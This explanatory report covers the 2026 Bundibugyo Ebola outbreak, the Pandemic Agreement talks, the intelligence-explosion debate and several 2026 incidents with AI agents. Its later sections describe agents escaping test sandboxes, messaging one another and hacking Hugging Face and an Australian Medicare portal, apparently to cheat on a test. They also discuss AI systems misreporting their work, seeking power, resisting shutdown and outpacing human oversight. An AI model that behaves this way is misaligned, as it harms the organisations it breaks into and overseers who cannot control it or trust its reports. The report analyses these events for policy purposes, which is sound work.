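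According to The Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026), genetic sequencing indicates that the virus had been circulating since mid-February. The first known patient was a health worker in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province in north-eastern Congo, who fell ill in late April. Health workers usually catch Ebola from patients, so there were almost certainly earlier cases. MyJoyOnline reported that mourners who blamed his death on a mystical illness touched his body at the funeral, and that Congo's health minister said cases exploded afterwards.

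The laboratory in Bunia tested its first samples on 30 April and got negative results, according to Michigan Public (2026). Its GeneXpert machine used a test that detects only the Zaire species of Ebola virus. WZID's *Congo reports sharp rise in Ebola cases* quotes officials saying that local authorities took the negative results to mean there was no Ebola. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who directs Congo's national biomedical research institute, told reporters that the laboratory set the samples aside when it should have sent them to Kinshasa. When samples were sent, they arrived at 17°C instead of 4°C and in quantities too small for many tests, according to MyJoyOnline. The only other Congolese laboratory able to identify the virus was in Goma, which rebels controlled.

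WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. Investigators arrived on 13 May, and on 15 May the Kinshasa laboratory confirmed Bundibugyo virus. By then, Congo had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. An outbreak notice by WHO (2026) refers to "a critical four-week detection gap", but the dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are 19 days apart. If the sequencing is right, the gap was about three months. Either way, officials missed the seven-day detection target.

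Early on Sunday 17 May, two days after confirmation, Tedros consulted the Congolese and Ugandan health ministers and then declared a PHEIC. In remarks that WHO (2026) published on 20 May, he said that no Director-General had previously done so before convening an emergency committee. WHO's outbreak notice dates the declaration to 16 May, but the formal determination, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), is dated 17 May, and *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives the same date. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with Tedros that this was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

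The fast declaration did not contain the epidemic:

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths | New cases per day since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | 125 | 17 | |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 62 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | 75 |
| 3 November | 10,668 | 5,198 | 68 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 68 |
| 1 December | 12,484 | 6,162 | 62 |

The figures up to 17 November come from WHO, including *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (WHO, 2026) for August and a notice (WHO, 2026) for 17 November. *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (Herriman, 2026) gives the latest count from Congolese officials. The only larger Ebola outbreak was the West African epidemic of 2014–16, which had more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths.

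The last column shows that the epidemic stopped accelerating some time before September. The total has kept rising by 60 to 75 confirmed cases a day, which could mean that each patient infects about one other person, or that laboratories and health teams can't find more cases than that. There is some reason to suspect undercounting. In August Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, estimated that the true total might be three times the confirmed one. Reuters' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak* mentions an analysis of satellite images suggesting that officials had missed many deaths in two badly affected areas.

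### Why the epidemic grew so large

Late detection, the lack of a vaccine, insecurity and funding problems all contributed to the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak, and it is hard to say how much each mattered. Using the wrong test is the best-known mistake, and MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) reports that experts blame it for part of the delay. But only 15 days passed between the first negative results and the confirmation. In West Africa in 2014, cases doubled every 16 to 30 days, and at that pace a 15-day delay multiplies cases by 1.4 to 1.9. The virus had already been spreading for perhaps ten weeks when the laboratory tested its first sample. WHO thinks health workers were slow to suspect Ebola because other infections with similar symptoms were circulating in the area.

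The late start overwhelmed contact tracing, in which health workers find everyone a patient may have infected and check on them for 21 days. Reuters' *'Breakneck' Ebola epidemic in Congo outpaces world's response* (2026) reports that a week after confirmation, teams had found and followed up only 7% of 1,261 listed contacts. By mid-November they were following about 82% of listed contacts, according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026). But only 15% of new cases came from known contacts, so the virus was mostly spreading among people who were not on the lists.

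Health workers had no vaccine, unlike in 2018, but that alone can't explain the size of the epidemic. Congo ended a Bundibugyo outbreak in 2012 after 59 cases without a vaccine. Uganda also had none in 2026 and stopped the virus after 20 cases and two deaths. In eastern Congo, health workers had the Ervebo vaccine from 2018 to 2020, and that outbreak still reached about 3,500 cases.

Researchers responded quickly. IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026), a statement from the secretariat that monitors the 100 Days Mission, counts the days from 17 May. WHO approved the first Bundibugyo-specific test for emergency use on day 46. The University of Oxford began testing a vaccine in people on day 57, and the American company Moderna followed on day 78. By day 100, however, no vaccine had been shown to work, and health workers still had no rapid test they could use in people's homes and villages.

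The first trial of a Bundibugyo-specific vaccine in Congo began on 30 November, day 197. Vanguard's *Volunteers get Ebola candidate vaccine in DR Congo as trial begins* (2026) reports that the trial will start with 200 contacts of patients and that WHO hopes for the first results in January 2027. Since October, researchers have also been testing whether Ervebo, a vaccine for a related virus, gives some protection against Bundibugyo. Scientists had known about Bundibugyo for 19 years, so a prototype vaccine could have passed its first safety trials by May.

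Insecurity slowed nearly every part of the Ebola response, and WHO calls it the greatest obstacle to expanding that response. Fighting kept health teams out of some communities and made it harder to transport samples. In some places the public also attacked the teams. Crowds burned isolation tents to recover relatives' bodies, and *Deaths in Congo’s Ebola outbreak reach 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (Kitsa Musayi, 2026) describes young people stoning a clinic in Beni after Ebola workers visited. Many families avoid treatment centres, and WHO reports that 452 of the 720 deaths recorded in the three weeks before 17 November happened outside them.

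The comparison with Uganda fits that judgement, since Uganda faced the same virus with no vaccine but was not at war. However, Uganda also detected the virus early. Doctors there admitted their first patient on 11 May and had a diagnosis four days later, so Uganda's success could be due to peace, early detection or both. The timing of the attacks in DR Congo also complicates the case for blaming insecurity a little. Vanguard's *Ebola deaths in DR Congo top 6,000* (2026) quotes Tedros as saying that attacks became more frequent after the end of October, but the epidemic had grown fastest months earlier. Ituri was already dangerous then, with more than 100,000 people newly displaced in the two months before the declaration.

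Funding is the hardest cause to assess. Aid workers said that cuts by the United States and other donors had weakened disease surveillance in eastern Congo before the outbreak. That is plausible, but Tedros said in May that it was too early to tell (Reuters, 2026). Better funding also would not have enabled the GeneXpert test to detect another species.

After the declaration, slow payment and poor allocation were bigger problems than the total amount of money. The Independent Panel found that by 23 August donors had pledged $1.3 billion for a plan costing $518 million, but had paid out only $333 million. Research and access to medical products had received $80 million against a budget of $68 million, while patient care had received about $750,000 of the $66.5 million it needed. These figures are rough because they come from a public tracker that omits American aid and does not match Africa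 CDC's own total. Insurance that pays out automatically is one proposed remedy for slow payments.

In November, WHO and Africa CDC published a new plan. It requires $1.576 billion over six months, about three times the cost of the earlier plan, according to Yeni Safak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026).

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, and the causes overlap because fighting also delays diagnosis and would hinder vaccination. Based on the comparisons, late detection and insecurity together seem to have mattered more than the lack of a vaccine. Funding seems to have mattered mainly because it reached clinics and communities late.

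### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to improve on the response to COVID-19. No country can sign it yet, because they have not agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Once they do, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports a new deadline of May 2027.

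The agreement already outlines a bargain. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them, with at least half of that share donated. The dispute is over how binding each side's promise should be.

Many developing countries want companies to sign contracts before they use pathogen samples and genetic sequences, and want databases to record who has used them. They have good reason to be distrustful. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to afford. WHO's members responded with a 2011 agreement, limited to influenza, under which vaccine manufacturers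 promise products in return for samples. A company can now design a vaccine from a published sequence without receiving a sample, so a country that shares a sequence without conditions has little left to bargain with.

European governments and drug companies are more worried about delay. Moderna gave its first volunteer a COVID-19 vaccine on 16 March 2020, nine weeks after scientists put the genome online for anyone to use. Requiring researchers to register or negotiate first might slow such work. Companies might also avoid pathogens that came with expensive or uncertain obligations, which would leave fewer products to share. The United States, where several of the largest manufacturers are based, has left both WHO and the negotiations.

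Open access speeds up vaccine development, and binding contracts could speed up delivery to the countries that need the vaccine. The two are connected, because a government that expects to receive vaccines last has less reason to report an outbreak promptly. A short registration form would probably delay research very little, but negotiating a separate contract during an outbreak could delay it a great deal. Standard contracts that companies sign in advance would address much of both sides' concerns, though not the companies' objection to the cost.

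Both sides can cite the Ebola epidemic. Oxford had a vaccine in human trials within two months of the declaration, but according to WSOC-TV's *First vaccine designed to protect against rare virus that causes Ebola*, nobody knows what a dose will cost or when it will be widely available. The 20% share would not have helped Congo even if the agreement had been in force, because it applies only in a pandemic emergency. Negotiators still have to decide what companies owe in smaller emergencies. Governments began this process in December 2021, so even if they meet the new deadline, they will have taken almost five and a half years to produce an agreement that countries can sign.

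## The technological singularity and loss of control over AI

An uncontrolled outbreak grows at a fairly steady rate at first. In an intelligence explosion the growth rate would itself keep rising, because each AI system would help to build a better one sooner. An institution that was fast enough in January might be too slow by June. People who expect a technological singularity usually combine three claims, which need separate evidence:

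1. AI will speed up its own improvement.
2. The speed-up will be abrupt, with years of progress in months.
3. People will lose control of the resulting systems.

A person can believe that AI will speed up its own improvement and still expect the effect to be modest. People could also lose control of AI gradually, without an intelligence explosion.

### From Good to Chalmers

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

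AI that improves itself may not produce a singularity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the process can fizzle out even when machines do all the work. I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, but he did not argue that it would be docile.

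Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He expected superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He mainly claimed that nobody could predict what would happen afterwards. He also doubted that people could keep such a system confined. He argued that a system thinking a million times faster than its overseers would have the equivalent of years to devise helpful-sounding advice that led them to release it. The argument holds only if the speed gap is enormous and the overseers act on the advice.

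The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more carefully in 2010. His version requires a gain in intelligence to bring a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system can build a successor 10% more capable than itself, ten generations multiply capability by 2.6. If the gain halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers allowed decades between the main stages and treated control as a separate problem. Others separate the ideas less carefully. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events.

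### A simple model

Economists have since turned Chalmers's premise into something people can try to measure. Let I be the total research done so far, and suppose that the capability of AI software equals I<sup>r</sup>. The number r is then how many times capability doubles when total research doubles. While people do the research, I grows as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, the pace of research depends on the capability of the software:

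rate of growth of I = I<sup>r</sup>

Start from I = 1, and let one unit of time be the time in which research at the starting pace would double I. The solutions are

- r = 0.8: I = (1 + 0.2t)<sup>5</sup>
- r = 1: I = e<sup>t</sup>
- r = 1.2: I = 1/(1 − 0.2t)<sup>5</sup>

Raising each to the power r gives the capability of the software:

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
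| 2 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 4 | 10 | 55 | 15,625 |
| 5 | 16 | 148 | Infinite |

The curves separate because doubling capability makes research go twice as fast but also means the next doubling needs more research than the last. With r at 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research, so it takes 11% less time. With r at 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much and takes 19% more time. Small differences in r around 1 therefore determine whether progress accelerates or slows.

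The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find. His evidence includes a finding by the economist Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is a strong point against Good's "unquestionably", but ideas get harder to find in every column of the table, including the one that reaches infinity. In the chip data, density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, which makes r about 5. Research doesn't explain all of that growth, because chip makers also spent heavily on new factories, but the example still shows that ideas can become much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

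### Estimating r

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, estimates r for AI software in the same way, by comparing growth in output with growth in effort. For example, r is 1 if software efficiency and the amount of research both triple each year, and about 1.5 if efficiency grows fivefold while research triples. Eth and Davidson (2025) used this kind of evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

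The data for estimating r are poor. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges included values below 1, and the widest went from 0.38 to 2.71. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field. Computing power grew quickly in those years, so some of the progress they credited to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make r look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low.

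Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, adds two more unknowns: how much faster research becomes when AI first takes it over, and how far software can improve before it hits a limit. Holding computing power fixed, Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They think a more dramatic explosion is unlikely, and put the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%.

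A paper from September 2026 turned estimates of r into a timetable. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They start from evidence that software improvements halve the computing power needed to train a given system about every 4.5 months. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, they calculate that after full automation each such step would take 76% as long as the one before. Nine steps would take

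4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

The averages oddly assume that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that economists normally expect less than a doubling, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in each other's way. If doubling the researchers exactly doubles the pace and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If r is below 1, the speed-up never reaches tenfold.

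### Why capability cannot become infinite

Hardly anyone who works on these models expects infinite capability. The formula reaches infinity at time 5, so it must stop fitting before then, and Ord's paper is mostly about why. AI improves in rounds. In each round, a person or an AI system designs a change, trains a new system and deploys it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Unless generation times shrink towards zero, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity.

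In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how AI progress could reach a singularity. In his example, AIs doing research take two years to double computing speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, growth would become exponential after five doublings, nearly four years in. Speed would still multiply by 4,096 every year, too fast for a legislature to keep up.

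Training time is the main obstacle to short rounds of AI improvement. Chan and colleagues note that a training run for a frontier model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest ways around this, and researchers can already improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way.

The computing needed for experiments is a more serious limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. A day of research takes an AI system about 500,000 tokens, so OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers. Their range is 2 million to 200 million, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. But these researchers would all need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and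 colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and nearly all the rest on experiments.

Researchers have not settled whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. If small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale, it might. Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example of the pessimistic case, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either computing power or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. With computing power fixed at 100, better algorithms can raise capability to 10,000 but no further.

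Thorstad also objects that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess programs. Ord replies that this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. The same programs have improved linearly by rating and exponentially by odds, and neither measure is obviously the right one for intelligence. This weakens both Thorstad's argument and any confident claim that intelligence is growing exponentially.

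Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text teaches them too little about how the physical world works. Even if he is right, an explosion in AI research remains possible, because most of that research happens on computers, where a system can test a change and measure the result. Good automated researchers might even find the method that LeCun thinks is missing, unless finding it takes the kind of understanding that language models lack.

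### Time horizons

METR's measure of task length is the most widely quoted sign of speed. METR takes its tasks mostly from software work, times skilled people on them, and fits a curve of roughly this form to the AI systems' results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every three months when measured only from 2024 onward.

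Succeeding half the time is a low standard for work that matters. If b is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR says its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the trend became hard to follow at its most interesting point.

Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete) would reach about ten working months by then if it doubled every four months, or about six working weeks if it doubled every seven. Neither figure is much evidence about a singularity. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. Such a system might still be poor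 at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

### AI doing AI research

Direct evidence about AI's role in AI research comes mostly from AI companies. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the research and development figures, and no outsider has repeated them. The company also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress.

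If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace would require automating half the work, and a tenfold speed-up would require automating 90%. The absence of a twofold acceleration so far is therefore weak evidence against one later. Even a few tasks that AI can't do could greatly limit the speed-up. If people still had to do 5% of the work at their old pace, research could never go more than 20 times as fast.

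Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole feedback loop. They call the threshold self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up with no additional staff or chips. It requires

return to research × gain in research from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

Each factor is a ratio of percentage changes. They take the return to research (r, but with computing counted as part of the research effort) to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and on that scale the last factor is about 6.5. The middle factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

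The best available estimate is that each point a model gains raises staff productivity by 9%. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that its AI made them about four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when any benefit was doubtful. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But an average over many months hides any recent rise, and Cunningham's team believes the benefit per point is increasing. The threshold is also uncertain, and would fall to about 11% if the return to research were 1.4. So the calculation is decent evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about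 2028.

Other signs are mixed. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview chose better next steps in AI research than human researchers did 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Many people had expected humans to remain better at judging what to try next. Yet GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Forecasts also vary. In a small study published by METR in August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20% chance that one measure of AI progress would triple its growth rate by 2029, while the typical superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave an 8% chance. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

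Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence but has not started. Chan's coauthors include Clark and Pachocki, who both work for companies that gain when people believe AI is powerful. This conflict of interest is a reason to want independent measurements, though the group also states plainly where evidence is missing.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this attention to laboratories is misplaced. They expect AI to change the world over decades, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. The argument is persuasive for hospitals and law courts, but less so for AI research, where a company can start using a new system the day it makes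 it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an outcome in which both sides would be partly right, with AI rapidly getting better at mathematics, software and improving algorithms while the wider economy changes slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. It would still be dangerous if the rapidly improving skills included breaking into computers.

### From rapid improvement to loss of control

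A very fast research programme would not necessarily lead to a loss of control, since it might produce systems that do exactly what their operators want. The argument that systems would not do what their operators want begins with how developers set goals. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train a system on examples and scores, and it learns whatever behaviour scored well. A system that earns rewards when its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so there is little doubt that training can go wrong in this way. But a system can cheat on a test without having any lasting aim beyond it.

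According to this argument, a small error in an AI system's goal could become a large danger because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power or access, and impossible to achieve after someone switches the system off. A capable system might therefore seek resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal, even if it neither hates people nor wants to live. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept this reasoning but insist that it depends on the system's objective and the constraints around it. For example, a system that has to translate one page by noon gains nothing from acquiring a data centre.

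The reasoning applies best to systems that plan over long periods and have room to choose their methods, which companies want from an automated researcher. There is already some evidence that a narrow task can lead to unauthorised access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This behaviour is still very different from a general drive for power. Training also selects goals instead of drawing them at random, so most trained systems will not necessarily seek power, even though most possible goals would favour doing so.

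Rapid AI improvement matters most for human oversight. If a company had 1,000 people who could each check ten changes a day, they could check every change when AI proposed 10,000 a day, but only 10% at 100,000 and 1% at a million. Staff who no longer do the research may also lose the skill to recognise a bad change. Chan and colleagues warn that a flawed system could pass its flaws on to its successors, and faster progress leaves less time to find a flaw before the next system depends on it.

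Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

gap = capability of AI − capacity to control it

They admit that nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so the formula is shorthand. A widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards may have started with plenty of margin. The obvious remedy is to use AI to check AI, so that checking could speed up too, but Chan and colleagues say that nobody can yet do this reliably. The argument probably depends most on whether researchers solve that problem before they automate most AI research.

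Finally, the system has to be able to stay out of control, which takes more than intelligence. It needs access to computers outside its developer's reach, electricity and repairs for those computers, a way to keep running after people notice, and the skill to counter attempts to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor stress the difference between intelligence and power, and think people can withhold power even from very capable systems. People can, but businesses have a strong incentive to grant it, because an AI system that can spend money and run software is much more useful than one that can only give advice.

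Even if every step in this argument is plausible, the conclusion can be unlikely. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 6%. At 90% each, it is 66%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a more detailed argument with six premises to estimate about a 5% risk of existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The figures are personal judgements, but stating them helps readers see which premise they disagree with.

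Extinction would require still more, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts it has to explain why survival and recovery would fail everywhere. They also describe how people could gradually lose control without an intelligence explosion or a rebellion, by handing one decision after another to AI systems until they had no realistic way to take those decisions back.

### How much time each view leaves

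Using Chan and colleagues' central figures, progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. The formula reaches infinity at about 19 months, so something must slow progress before then. A law that takes effect three years after drafting begins would be far too late if drafting began on the day of full automation. If drafting began in December 2026 and full automation came in mid-2028, the law would take effect in December 2029, roughly when progress reached ten times today's pace. It would also have to work for systems that its drafters could not have tested.

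If the feedback stays below the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate, AI progress would not suddenly break from its trend. It could still be fast, since it would continue to depend on how quickly companies add staff and chips. But officials could watch the trend, correct their mistakes and expect next year to look something like this one.

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, governments have decades to regulate AI in most of the economy, which is enough time for ordinary regulation. Slow adoption gives less protection against the few uses that do not depend on it, since a criminal can use a capable hacking system before hospitals have adopted AI. If LeCun is right, the time available depends on a discovery that nobody has made. It could come next year or in 20 years, and officials would learn little from a long wait about how quickly change would follow.

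Gradual loss of control gives institutions the most time to respond, but when to act is least obvious, since no single decision to delegate to AI looks like an emergency. In a fast intelligence explosion, institutions would struggle to see the start, because for a while the only people able to detect the first signs may be those racing to build the AI.

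## How quickly governments and companies have reacted to AI dangers

In 2026 AI companies were the first to see some signs of trouble, though the incidents were far smaller than anything in the singularity argument. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own by running code or using websites, got into other organisations' computers while companies were testing or training them. The damage was limited. Companies and governments have since published enough dates to show how long much of the response took.

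| Whose AI, and whom it affected | When it happened (2026) | When the developer knew | When others knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Related alerts on 27 June and 5 July, connection made on 20 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July and learned its source on 20 July | Training pause, then a California lawsuit on 16 November |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September and officials saw the email the next day | Government review, with a law planned for 2027 |
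| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | Anthropic paused some tests and training |
| Google | May | By September | Google confirmed it in September | Google signed a voluntary accord on 29 September |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with some safeguards switched off so the results would reflect their full ability. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, apparently to cheat on the test. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026).

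Hugging Face noticed the break-in without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI did not know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, after an alert about a different problem, and told Hugging Face the same day. It announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

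OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. Its technical report on the incident shows that staff had detected problems earlier. In late May an internal team saw signs that agents were leaving messages for one another and going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to the hacking test, but they advised that there was no need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, the staff found that agents had taken over part of an internal system. They shut that system down, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July, four days before the break-in began.

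OpenAI had a relevant alert two weeks before the attack but failed in assessing it and deciding what to do. The managers responsible for incidents did not understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

This looks easier in hindsight than it was, since security teams deal with many false alarms. But OpenAI also had a better tool that it wasn't using, the automatic checks in its products. When it later ran records of the attack through these checks, they flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had also failed to monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

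### The Medicare portal and other cases

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. Government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show where the delays occurred. Nobody noticed the breach for up to 55 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. OpenAI emailed a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and the message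 went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The company replied that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The usual reasons to wait for better information are weak here, because an early email takes little effort and can be corrected later, whereas each day of silence left a security hole open to anyone else who found it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told members of parliament that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner".

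Keeping a breach from the public is easier to defend than keeping it from the victim, because publicity about an unfixed vulnerability can attract criminals. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. The framework has a "Slow Track" for cases that affect other organisations, which may explain why the breach was left out, but Services Australia needed the information as soon as OpenAI had it.

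Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own. OpenAI found it only by going back through billions of test and training runs. The company says the wider search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. No government agency could do this search without access to OpenAI's records.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. This came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which may have prompted Anthropic to check. Google took about four months to confirm its incident from May. According to NPR, Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

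Nobody outside the companies knows how complete this list is. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI told NPR that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

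### How quickly companies stopped

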